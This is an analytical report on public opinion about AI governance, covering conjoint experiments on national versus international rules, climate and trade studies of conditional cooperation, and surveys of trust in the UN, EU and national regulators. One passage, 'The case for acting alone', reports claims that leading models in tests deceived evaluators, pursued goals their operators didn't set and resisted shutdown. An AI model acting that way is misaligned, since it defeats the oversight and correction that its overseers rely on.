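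The gap also doesn't show whether most people prefer international rules. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an effect of this kind can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because people with strong views count for more. In a hypothetical public, 37% always choose the international proposal. The other 63% choose mainly by whether the rules promote safety or innovation, and choose national rules if both proposals have the same aim. When a national proposal is paired with an international one, the aims match half the time, and in those pairs the majority picks national rules. In the other half, it picks each level equally often, so it picks the international proposal in a quarter of all the pairs. International proposals therefore win 37% + 63% × 1/4, or about 53%, which is almost exactly what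 Lundgren and Tallberg found, although 63% of this public prefers national rules.

Methodologists disagree about how much this matters. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the usual effect is the wrong measure of what people prefer, because it mixes their preferences with the make-up of the proposals they happened to see. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defend it, arguing that a single issue almost never decides a real election, so the strength of people's views should count. An AI agreement would also have many other features, so the 3 points are relevant to how popular it might be, but they are a poor basis for saying that most people want international rules.

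### Seven countries

The average does not show the large differences between countries. A negative number in this table means that respondents preferred the other option, so Chinese respondents favoured national rules by 4 points.

| Country | International over national (points) | 95% interval | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over companies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | 3.9 to 10.1 | 14.2 | −3.0 |
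| India | 5.4 | 2.6 to 8.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.2 | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| UK | 3.4 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| US | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.7 | 1.3 | 10.5 |

The public in five countries preferred international rules, though the British result is less certain than the others. Only 3% of the British respondents, about 60 people, had a low level of education, so Dynata's weighting corrected for this by giving some people as much weight as 16 average respondents. The Indian and South African samples had the same problem, so their intervals are also wide. The unweighted results were in the same direction.

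Countries with stronger preferences for safety did not consistently have stronger preferences for international rules. Germany and the UK cared most about safety but had only moderate preferences for international rules. India had one of the stronger preferences for international rules, but its preference for safety was not statistically significant. China's preference for safety was not significant either.

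The overall gap of 2.9 points also depends on counting each country about equally. China and India have roughly 1.4 billion people each, far more than the other five countries combined. Weighting by population would reduce the gap to about 1 point, barely distinguishable from zero. The pooled result is a fair summary of opinion in the seven countries, but not a measure of world opinion.

In the US, people chose the international proposal 50.3% of the time when the levels differed, with an interval from about 49% to 51.5%. This is close to the 51–49 split in Fox's poll, though the surveys asked different questions. An even split doesn't necessarily mean Americans are indifferent, since Democrats' and Republicans' opposing preferences may have cancelled out, as they did in that poll. Lundgren and Tallberg don't give results by party.

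### Stronger preferences in warfare

The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI. The gap was 5.0 points in warfare (3.7 to 6.4), compared with 2.2 in the workplace (0.8 to 3.5) and 1.6 in policing (0.2 to 2.9). Even in warfare, people chose the international proposal only about 54% of the time when the levels differed.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people want international rules for warfare because its effects clearly cross borders. One country's drones endanger its neighbours, whereas a police force that misuses facial recognition mostly harms people at home. This explanation is sensible, but the introductions to the three subjects may have contributed to the result. Before judging the warfare proposals, respondents read that some people worry about arms races and compliance with "international laws of war". The introductions to the workplace and policing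 mentioned job losses, bias and privacy, but not other countries. An experimenter could check this by removing the reference to international laws, or by telling respondents that companies can move jobs abroad to escape strict rules on AI at work.

Other publics wanted international rules for military AI more than for any other use, but Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for it, and Americans showed no significant preference. The Chinese opposition is a problem for any plan to start with a treaty on weapons.

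### Internationalists, the left and the right

Before the experiment, respondents said how much they agreed that their country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who agreed with people who disagreed, leaving out those in the middle. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed showed almost no preference between national and international rules.

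The first result is nearly true by definition, and mainly suggests that respondents understood what "international" meant. The second is more surprising, because people who put sovereignty first did not, on average, choose national rules. Perhaps they saw no threat to sovereignty in a proposal that mentioned no foreign inspectors or penalties.

The researchers pooled all seven countries, so differences between countries may account for part of the gap, as with the nationalists in the six-country experiment. Internationalist attitudes were relatively common in Brazil and India, where people also preferred international rules, and less common in the US, where people didn't prefer international rules.

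Left–right ideology made no clear difference to any of the three preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would favour government regulation more, but found only limited support for this. They measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and whether governments should provide for everyone. These are economic questions, and someone who wants lower taxes has no particular reason to want national AI rules.

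This result is compatible with the wide partisan gap in Fox's poll. The three questions don't cover alliances or the UN, which American parties also disagree about, and a pooled result can hide a division that exists in only one country.

Respondents who saw AI as a risk preferred safety much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. The two groups differed less on whether governments or companies should have authority and on whether the rules should be national or international. If this holds, a frightening AI accident would increase demand for safety rules but would not necessarily make people want a treaty.

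Highly educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also preferred international rules about as strongly as people with none of these advantages. The difference was 1.5 points, with the first group's preference stronger, and could be due to chance. But they cared 8.5 points less about safety.

### Whether AI powers guard an advantage

The two countries that didn't prefer international rules, China and the US, are also the two leading AI powers. Lundgren and Tallberg connect these facts, citing earlier research on trade and environmental politics in which people's preferences reflected their country's competitive position. On this view, people in a leading country have more to lose from rules that bind everyone.

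The explanation fits the Chinese result on warfare, where giving up a lead would be most dangerous, but it fits the American result poorly. American companies have at least as much of a lead to protect as Chinese ones, so Americans should also have preferred national rules, but they were evenly divided. The researchers also list the UK among the leading AI powers, yet British respondents preferred international rules.

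A defender could reply that responses depend on whether people believe their country is ahead, and many Americans think China is. The survey didn't ask respondents who they thought was ahead, so it can't test this. It also compares only two countries, China and the US, with five others, so anything else that distinguishes those two could explain the pattern equally well.

Trust in their own government is another possible explanation for Chinese respondents' views. They preferred government to company authority by 10.5 points, the largest such gap in any country. Someone who is comfortable with the state regulating AI may see little need to involve other governments, whatever China's position in the race. But trust in one's own country is common elsewhere too. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports a Pew poll in 25 countries in which people tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more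 than they trusted the EU, China or the US. Lundgren and Tallberg also found essentially no correlation between confidence in one's government and internationalism (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). That figure covers all seven countries together, so trust could still matter within China. Comparing Chinese respondents who have high and low confidence in their government could show whether it does.

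Chinese respondents may also have been cautious about what they told a survey company, since people under an authoritarian government can have good reason to avoid seeming disloyal. Choosing national rules might have felt safer than choosing foreign ones. Conjoint experiments are popular for sensitive subjects because a respondent's choice could always be due to another feature of the proposal. But *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto, 2022) noted that before that study there was no direct evidence that this works. Evidence about people hiding embarrassing opinions also might not apply to people who fear their government.

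Chinese respondents may have answered cautiously. Their answers on whether AI needs regulation varied much less than those in any other country, and they gave all the proposals higher ratings. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute the high ratings to a different way of using rating scales, which is as plausible as caution. Respondents who wanted to repeat the official position would not necessarily have chosen national rules, because the Chinese government has promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

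These explanations may all be partly right. Competition alone is the least convincing explanation for the results in both countries, because it predicts a preference that Americans didn't have.

### Whether policy is out of step with the public

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want. They describe American policy as favouring innovation, company self-regulation and national rules, the least popular combination in the experiment. The most popular was safety, government authority and international rules. Their published estimates allow a comparison of five combinations, where each figure is the predicted chance that people would choose a proposal of that kind:

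| Aim, authority and level | All seven countries | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, government, international | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| Safety, government, national | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| Innovation, government, national | 44% | 43% | 57% |
| Innovation, companies, international | 44% | 40% | 42% |
| Innovation, companies, national | 41% | 40% | 46% |

The most and least popular combinations are 18 points apart. Safety accounts for more than 12 of those points, while making the rules international adds only 3. National safety rules from governments would be nearly as popular as international safety rules, and far more popular than international rules designed to promote innovation.

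The claim of misalignment is therefore convincing on safety in some countries, including the US. Other surveys support it. YouGov found that majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries put effective regulation ahead of encouraging AI development. This was soon after European leaders at a summit in Paris had called for less regulation and more investment. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concluded from an April 2025 survey that citizens don't want AI rules weakened.

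The claim is much weaker on national or international authority. The US public has no clear preference, so the US isn't defying it by keeping AI rules national. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so when Lundgren and Tallberg say that China's approach diverges from citizens' preferences on the level of regulation, this is true only of the average citizen across the seven countries. As far as this experiment can show, the two governments whose participation matters most for a global agreement are under little public pressure to seek one.

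The ratings also suggest that few people would be outraged by the less popular options. On the 7-point scale, the predicted rating is about 4.8 for the most popular combination and 4.5 for the least popular, both slightly above the neutral point of 4. International rules added only 0.06 points to a proposal's rating.

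## Does support depend on what other countries do

In climate surveys, most people want their own country to cut emissions whatever other countries do, although support rises when others take part. Opinion on AI may not follow the same pattern, because a country that limits AI alone could fall behind a rival. Pollsters have rarely asked whether support for AI limits depends on what other countries do. A few AI questions mention a rival's conduct, but none of those found compares support for the same limits with and without the rival.

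### Fairness, effectiveness and unconditional support

Voters may have different reasons for supporting an AI treaty that China has signed. Some may think it unfair for their country to restrict AI while China doesn't. Others may think the limits can't prevent a disaster unless every leading developer follows them. Still others may want the limits whatever China does.

An ordinary poll records the same "support" in each case. To tell the reasons apart, a researcher has to vary China's participation and, separately, how well the limits would work:

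| Reason for support | Effect of China joining | Effect of China joining if the limits work equally well either way |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Support rises | Support still rises |
| Effectiveness | Support rises | No change |
| Unconditional | No change | No change |

Comparing different kinds of people also helps test whether fairness and effectiveness matter. China's participation should make the most difference to people who generally give only when others give if fairness matters, and to those who worry most about AI if effectiveness matters.

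*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) also describes a reaction that would hurt cooperation. Some people may counterbalance, doing more because other countries do less, or less because others do more. If counterbalancers were as common as people who follow other countries, average support would stay flat even though many people had changed their minds.

Tingley and Tomz distinguish two ways of responding to a country that won't cooperate. Intrinsic reciprocity means responding in the same field, for example by dropping AI limits when a rival does. Extrinsic reciprocity means responding in another field, such as trade. A voter can reject the first and support the second, which is roughly what they found for climate change.

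### What people say about acting alone on climate

Before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, the World Bank asked people in 16 countries whether their country should commit to limiting emissions if the others reached an agreement. It then asked whether their country would have a responsibility to act if the others failed to agree. Tingley and Tomz combined the two answers, with these results for the average country and three large emitters:

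| | Act either way | Refuse either way | Act only if others do | Act only if others don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 countries, average | 86% | 4% | 8% | 3% |
| China | 96% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| United States | 73% | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| Russia | 67% | 13% | 19% | 2% |

These questions probably overstate unconditional support, because "a responsibility to take steps" is vaguer than a commitment to limits, and it is awkward to deny a responsibility. But the German Marshall Fund got a similar result in 2009 when it asked a more neutral question, whether a country should do as much as it can or only as much as others do. Across the United States and 12 European countries, 79% of people chose as much as it can, and 76% of Americans did.

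Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' use of fossil fuels to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100 (the US should use much more) to 100 (much less). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use the same, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. The average didn't fall when other countries increased their use.

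Of these respondents, 55% gave the same answer in all five situations, 23% consistently followed other countries, and 5% consistently did the opposite. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to follow others (28% against 21%), so a preference for waiting on other countries isn't limited to people who already favour action. The party comparison is more useful than the overall averages because the sample came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and included twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

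People were less forgiving when they could punish a polluting country directly. Many supported economic sanctions and public criticism, especially if the country was breaking a treaty. If the same were true of AI, a rival's cheating would lead people to demand tighter chip export controls sooner than an end to safety rules at home.

### Experiments on climate agreements

Direct questions rely on people knowing how they would react. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, instead asked people in France, Germany, the UK and the US to choose between agreements with different costs, participation and enforcement. According to an earlier draft, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), YouGov surveyed 8,500 adults in the summer of 2012, and each compared four pairs of agreements.

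Cost mattered most. An extra $10 a month for the average household reduced support by 1.7 percentage points in the United States, and an extra £10 reduced it by 6.3 points in the UK. Support also rose with the number of countries taking part. An agreement with 80 countries was about 20% more likely to win support than one with 20, and expanding it to 160 added a further 10%. People also preferred monitoring by an independent body to governments monitoring themselves. A mild penalty for missing targets increased support, much as enforcement made AI proposals more popular in the six-country experiment.

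The draft contains evidence that the number of participating countries matters to people for reasons of both effectiveness and fairness. It mattered more to people who valued emission cuts, which is consistent with wanting the agreement to work. It also mattered more to people who had behaved reciprocally in a game about contributing to a shared fund, which fits a desire for others to do their part.

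But Tingley and Tomz reanalysed data from this experiment and found that people preferred broad agreements by about the same margin whatever the cost to their household. That is a little surprising if fairness is the main reason for the preference, because paying while others don't should feel more unfair as the cost rises.

In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022), Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout tested the effectiveness explanation directly. In April 2019 they asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the UK about a carbon tax in their own country. Half read that their country alone would introduce it, and half that other major economies would do so as well. A clear majority of 59% supported the tax if other economies joined, compared with 53% if their country acted alone, which was not a certain majority.

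Some respondents also read that most experts thought the tax would avoid either "most" or only "a few" of the damaging consequences of climate change. If other countries' participation matters only because it makes a policy work, the 6-point gap in support should have disappeared in both groups. It disappeared among people who read "a few", but among those who read "most", support still rose from 57% to 62% when other countries joined.

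Neither explanation fits both results. Perhaps people want other countries to share the burden only when a policy seems worth having. Respondents may also have ignored the experts, since it is hard to believe that a tax in France alone could prevent most climate damage. When asked what the tax would achieve, people expected joint action to help the environment more and distribute the costs more fairly.

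A 6-point gain is consistent with surveys in which four fifths of people say they would act regardless. In the average country in the World Bank's survey, 86% wanted action whatever other countries did, 8% wanted it only if others acted, and 3% wanted it only if others didn't. Support was therefore 94% if others acted and 89% if they didn't, a difference of 5 points. Even when most people's opinions are fixed, the rest can decide whether a policy has a majority.

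### When other countries fail to act

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2019), in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, studied the case closest to a broken AI agreement. They surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Some learned that coal use in another country or group of countries had increased or decreased, and how their own country's use compared. A control group learned nothing about coal. Everyone then chose between pairs of climate agreements.

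News that other countries were burning more coal didn't turn people against strong climate agreements, and it had virtually no effect in China. For the most popular agreement, the largest drop in the chance of acceptance that Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer report was 12 percentage points, after news of increased coal use in the UK, and that chance still exceeded 75%. Americans who learned about China's growing coal use became more supportive of including China and making the agreement legally binding.

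This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Respondents always had to choose one of two agreements, so anyone who had given up on agreements altogether could not say so. Respondents also learned about coal use, not about a country breaking a promise, and cutting coal makes local air cleaner whatever other countries do.

Possibly because of the political climate, most Chinese respondents misread the information showing that China's own coal use had grown. Excluding these respondents didn't significantly change the results. Later experiments in the same two countries found that other countries' behaviour does affect public opinion, but only in some circumstances (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022, *Domestic provision of global public goods*).

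A country's own promises may affect public support as much as other countries' promises do. In experiments reported in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019), Americans were much more supportive of emission controls when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though countries set their own non-binding targets under it. A non-binding statement on AI could therefore increase support for limits at home.

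### First steps towards a rival

Climate agreements include many countries, most of which are not rivals. The trade war between the United States and China more closely resembles the politics of AI. Researchers ran matching survey experiments on it in both countries, randomly varying which government cut its tariffs first and how the other responded.

When the rival had already cut its tariffs, most people wanted their own government to do the same. Approval ranged from 67% to 72% in the United States and from 77% to 84% in China, depending on whether the government made a smaller, equal or larger concession in return. So rivalry alone doesn't make people refuse to return a concession.

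A leader who makes the first concession takes a greater risk, because approval in both the United States and China fell sharply when the rival gave back less than it had received. Americans seemed to care more about fairness than about winning. Their approval was lower when their own government ignored a Chinese concession and the United States came out $100 billion ahead of China than when China ignored an American concession and the United States came out $100 billion behind.

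A government might try to avoid the risk of going first by promising to act only if others do. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such promises in three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased support abroad for ambitious climate policy. If people react to AI pledges the same way, an American offer to limit AI once China does would protect the president at home but do little to persuade the Chinese public.

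### AI questions about rivals and inspections

Few AI polls make support conditional on what other countries do. The only question found on whether a rival would keep an AI agreement comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group that sorts American voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". Its summary, published by mid-2024, gives no survey dates or sample size. It reports that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI, with 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats saying so. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal.

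Naming the Communist Party instead of China probably increased the distrust. More importantly, distrust alone doesn't indicate which policy people prefer. Someone who expects China to cheat may oppose any agreement or may want one with strict inspections.

The same project asked people twice about limiting AI in the United States. At first, 66% preferred policies that limited rapid development and 19% preferred policies that allowed it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, the figures were 50% and 33%. At least 16% of respondents stopped choosing limits, a much larger shift than in the carbon tax experiment.

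Part of that shift may come from the method. People who hear an argument and then get the same question again can guess that the pollster expects a different answer. The carbon tax experiment avoided this problem by giving each version of the question to different people. The poll's respondents also apparently heard no argument on the other side. Still, half of them wanted limits after hearing the best-known objection.

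Other polls come near the question without asking it:

| Condition | Nearest AI question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits if China agrees | None found | |
| Limits with inspections | University of Maryland votes on treaties that included inspections | The same treaty without inspections |
| Limits even if others refuse | Change Research question on stricter rules that might let China take the lead | Whether China had refused to accept limits |
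| Limits on every country | AI Policy Institute question on using the American lead | Whether other countries would consent |

A June 2024 poll reported by TIME found that 50% of American voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23% wanted it to race China. The 50% presumably includes people who would accept limits as long as they applied to every country. But the question was about American power, not an international agreement, and the institute that commissioned the poll favours caution on AI.

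Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Those respondents accepted a slower pace for their own country, but the question didn't specify whether China would slow down too.

In a poll by CBS News and YouGov, most Americans thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted to slow AI development down. The United States could do both only if it were far enough ahead or if China slowed down as well. Many of these people may therefore want something close to a reciprocal limit.

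A pollster could test whether support depends on what other countries do by telling a random third of a sample that China had refused to sign an agreement limiting AI, another third that it had signed, and the rest that it had signed and admitted inspectors.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

A country that cheats on an AI agreement might gain a decisive military or economic lead, whereas cheating on a climate agreement saves a country money on energy and causes harm to everyone else that builds up over decades. Respondents to the climate surveys could therefore support acting alone without wondering whether it would leave their country powerless against a rival.

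A decisive lead would also weaken reciprocity. Tingley and Tomz note that the fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if countries care enough about the future. Under a climate agreement or in a trade war, a country hurt by cheating can respond the following year. If cheating once on an AI agreement gave a country a decisive lead, the others might have no chance to respond, so voters would have good reason to demand proof of compliance beforehand.

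That proof may be harder to get for AI than for coal or tariffs. Coal-fired power stations are large, and countries publish figures on the fuel they burn. Satellites can find a big data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a bank's software. Tariffs are even easier to check than coal use, because importers pay them. People in the trade experiments may therefore have been willing to return concessions partly because they knew the concessions were real.

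Climate policy also has local benefits, such as cleaner air, which may explain why Americans didn't want to burn more fuel when others did. Similarly, a rule against biased hiring software protects workers whatever China does, so support for it should hardly depend on China. Support for a cap on the most powerful models may depend more on other countries, since the cap is partly meant to stop a danger that could come from any country. The climate findings are probably a better guide to opinion on AI rules with local benefits than on rules like the cap.

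Americans may support a treaty even when other countries might break it. In the University of Maryland survey, 74% still supported a treaty on autonomous weapons after reading that a ban could help enemies who ignored it.

### The case for acting alone

Supporters of regulation, as the AI Policy Institute presents their case, argue that in controlled tests leading models have pursued goals their operators didn't set, deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown, and that nobody has solved the problem of keeping more capable systems under human control. If that is right, a country that races ahead faces danger from its own AI first, which is a reason for restraint even if China doesn't join in. Opponents reply that premature rules would give up strategic ground to China.

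Much of this disagreement depends on how much danger a country adds by racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival is already racing. If the voter's own country joins in, the chance of a catastrophe for everyone rises from 10% to 15%, but the chance of the rival gaining a decisive lead falls from 60% to 30%. Restraint avoids 5 points of catastrophe risk but adds 30 points to the chance of the rival gaining that lead, so it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than six times as bad as the rival's lead. A voter who fears human extinction could easily think it would be.

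Now suppose the rival would build the dangerous system anyway, so joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 11%. The catastrophe would then have to be more than 30 times as bad. Two voters who are equally afraid of AI can therefore disagree about acting alone because one thinks their country's restraint would make the world safer and the other thinks it would make little difference. A limit that also binds the rival is easier for both voters to accept, because it reduces the danger from both countries and lowers the chance that either gains a decisive lead.

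Some people reject on moral grounds the argument that the US must keep up with China. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press that she didn't understand why Americans couldn't be "more humane" about AI than to say "they're doing it, so we have to do it" (Los Angeles Times). Swartz reports that a majority favors stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China, which suggests that many voters would agree with her.

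## Trust in the United Nations, the European Union and national governments to govern AI

In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and roughly as many trusted their own country to do so. Far fewer trusted the United States or China. Trust in the United Nations is harder to judge because the only percentages found on how it would handle AI come from Americans surveyed in 2018.

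### What a trust question measures

A person may think the UN would treat every country fairly but doubt that its inspectors could find a hidden data centre. The same person may think China could regulate AI very competently but expect it to bend the rules to favour Chinese companies. Whether that person wants either one to have power over their own country is a separate question. Someone in Ohio could admire the EU's AI law and still not want EU officials inspecting American companies.

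Dreksler and colleagues point out that a survey might measure trust through questions about a party's reliability, integrity or competence. The main surveys on AI regulators differ in which of these they stress. Pew Research Center asked how much people trusted each body to regulate AI "effectively", which is mostly about competence. The question in a 2018 American survey was about managing AI "in the best interests of the public", which is closer to fairness. Neither survey included a question about whether respondents would accept a body's decisions against their own country.

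### Four regulators in 25 countries

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report Pew's survey. It covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, nearly all by telephone or face to face, and 3,605 Americans in late March through a panel that Pew recruits at random. The table shows the percentage with "a lot of" or "some" trust in each regulator:

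| | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| South Africa | 64 | 42 | 50 | 57 |
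| Argentina | 33 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |

Across the countries surveyed, trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, and trust in the EU ranged from 72% in Nigeria to 26% in Brazil. Nigerians also trusted the United States and China the most. Trust in the United States was lowest in France, and trust in China was lowest in Japan.

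Majorities trusted the EU to govern AI in 13 of the 25 countries, but majorities trusted both the United States and China only in Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. This complicates plans that would have those two countries lead a coalition, such as the draft treaty on superintelligence.

In France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden, the share of people who trusted the EU to govern AI was within a point of the share who trusted their own country. Many people there may trust all public authorities to a similar degree. But in Greece and Italy, the two member countries where the fewest people trusted their own country, trust in the EU was higher by 16 and 5 points respectively. An international regulator may appeal to people who don't trust their own government.

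Opinion varies too much across Africa, Asia and Latin America to support any general claim about the developing world. Far more Nigerians trusted the United States and China to regulate AI than trusted Nigeria. Perhaps they doubt that a country without large AI companies can control AI. A tendency to give interviewers agreeable answers doesn't explain the gap, because it would have led them to rate their own country highly too. In Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, no more than 39% trusted any one regulator.

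Low trust can also reflect uncertainty rather than distrust. In Japan, 43% trusted the EU, 21% did not and 37% were not sure, so two thirds of those with an opinion trusted it. In Italy, a similar share, 42%, trusted the EU, but just as many distrusted it. A new global AI agency would be even less familiar than the EU is to the Japanese, so many people would probably have no opinion of it at first.

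Much of the trust was also weak. Only 8% of Americans had a lot of trust in their own country to regulate AI, and 6% had a lot in the EU. Even in the EU countries surveyed, no more than 23% had a lot of trust in the EU.

### Ranking first without winning most people over

Greeks trusted the EU more than the other three regulators, but only 38% trusted it and 58% had little or no trust in it.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* describes a 2023 global survey in which technology companies were the preferred regulator of AI. But only 21% of respondents said yes when asked directly whether they trusted these companies to regulate themselves. When a survey offers many possible regulators, responses are split among them, so one regulator can come first with a small share.

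The preference for UN leadership in the six-country conjoint experiment is a ranking of the same kind.

### Age, politics and feelings about AI

In 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). Spain had one of the largest gaps, with 54% of younger adults and 21% of older ones trusting China. In several countries, part of the gap arose because older people were more often unsure. In 10 countries, younger adults were also more likely to trust the United States. In Nigeria, 82% of them did, compared with 65% of older adults.

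Political differences were often wider, and they ran in opposite directions for the United States and the EU:

| Regulator | More trusting group | Less trusting group |
|---|---|---|
| US, rated by Australians | Right, 53% | Left, 15% |
| US, rated by Spaniards | Right, 45% | Left, 21% |
| US, rated by Americans | Republicans, 54% | Democrats, 36% |
| EU, rated by the Dutch | Left, 85% | Right, 61% |
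| EU, rated by Germans | Opponents of the AfD, 78% | Supporters of the AfD, 43% |

The AfD, or Alternative for Germany, is a right-wing populist party. Donald Trump returned to the presidency during the survey, so the right's greater trust in the United States may partly be trust in him. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party also trusted their own country more than other people did. Some of these gaps could therefore reverse after an election.

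Respondents seem to have relied on their overall opinion of each regulator. Among Poles who liked the EU, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who disliked it. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Few people can know much about how these governments regulate AI, so they may have only a general opinion to rely on. If so, the figures measure confidence in the regulators' work on AI less directly than they appear to.

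Trust was also lowest among the people who worry most about AI. In Greece, 62% of those more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, but only 30% of those more concerned than excited did. In 19 countries, the more concerned group was also less likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. This is a problem for supporters of an international agency, because the people with the most reason to want limits on AI have the least confidence in those who might set them. Perhaps worried people think AI is too hard for anyone to regulate.

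### How Americans rated the UN in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from 6 to 14 June 2018. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organisations on whether they would manage AI in the public's best interests, and five on whether they would develop it that way. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire* gives the full results. These are the main ones for managing AI:

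| Organisation | Great deal or fair amount of confidence | Not too much or none | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Partnership on AI | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| Non-government scientific organisations | 38% | 40% | 21% |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| United Nations | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| International organisations, such as the UN and EU | 28% | 56% | 15% |
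| US federal government | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Facebook | 21% | 65% | 13% |

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, and the Partnership on AI is an association of companies, academics and campaign groups. Americans rated their own federal government about the same as the UN, so their low confidence in the UN doesn't seem to come from a special suspicion of foreigners. Their confidence in an international research organisation was also 8 points higher than in the UN, a gap too large to be due to chance with about 750 to 800 people rating each.

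A global AI agency that looked like a scientific laboratory might therefore start with more public trust than one inside the UN. This fits the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that Americans ranked international scientific organisations first for making decisions about advanced AI. But CERN runs experiments and cannot inspect or punish anyone, so an agency with inspectors could lose this advantage.

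The US military had one of the highest ratings in the survey, with 49% of Americans confident in it to develop AI. Respondents rated the UN only on managing AI, so the two ratings aren't strictly comparable. But the difference in the question probably doesn't explain the 20-point gap between them, because seven organisations were rated on both questions and their ratings differed by about 6 points at most.

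The survey took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and just after the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook users' data. That scandal may have lowered Facebook's rating, although a small pilot survey in 2017 had already found that people distrusted Facebook unusually strongly.

Zhang and Dafoe also found that people's trust in these organisations did not predict their support for developing AI. They had expected that it might, because people who distrust the institutions behind genetically modified food and nanotechnology tend to be warier of those technologies. On a support scale from −2 to 2, none of the estimated effects for companies, international bodies or the US government exceeded 0.03, and all could have been due to chance.

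This null result deserves caution because the test wasn't in the plan that Zhang and Dafoe registered in advance. Their tables also show each type of organisation only relative to a group that includes universities and non-profits, with no separate figure for trust in general. The outcome measured was support for developing AI, so the test doesn't show whether distrust of the UN makes people less willing to let it govern AI. Of two people who distrust the UN equally, one could want AI developed quickly and oppose a UN agency, while the other could want AI stopped.

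### What people think of the UN now

More people like the UN than dislike it in most countries, but its reputation is getting worse. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports that a median of 55% had a favourable opinion and 37% an unfavourable one. Pew interviewed 45,658 people between 8 February and 13 May 2026. The question was about the UN in general and didn't mention AI.

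In Africa, favourable opinions of the UN ranged from 72% in Kenya to 49% in South Africa. In South-East Asia, 72% of Indonesians and 67% of Thais and Filipinos had a favourable opinion. In India, 40% were favourable and 18% unfavourable, while about four in ten gave no opinion. Favourable opinions were less common in Latin America, at 55% in Colombia, 47% in Brazil and 36% in Argentina. The UN might still have an advantage over a regulator like the EU in Brazil, where only 26% trusted the EU on AI, but people can have a favourable opinion of the UN without trusting it to govern AI.

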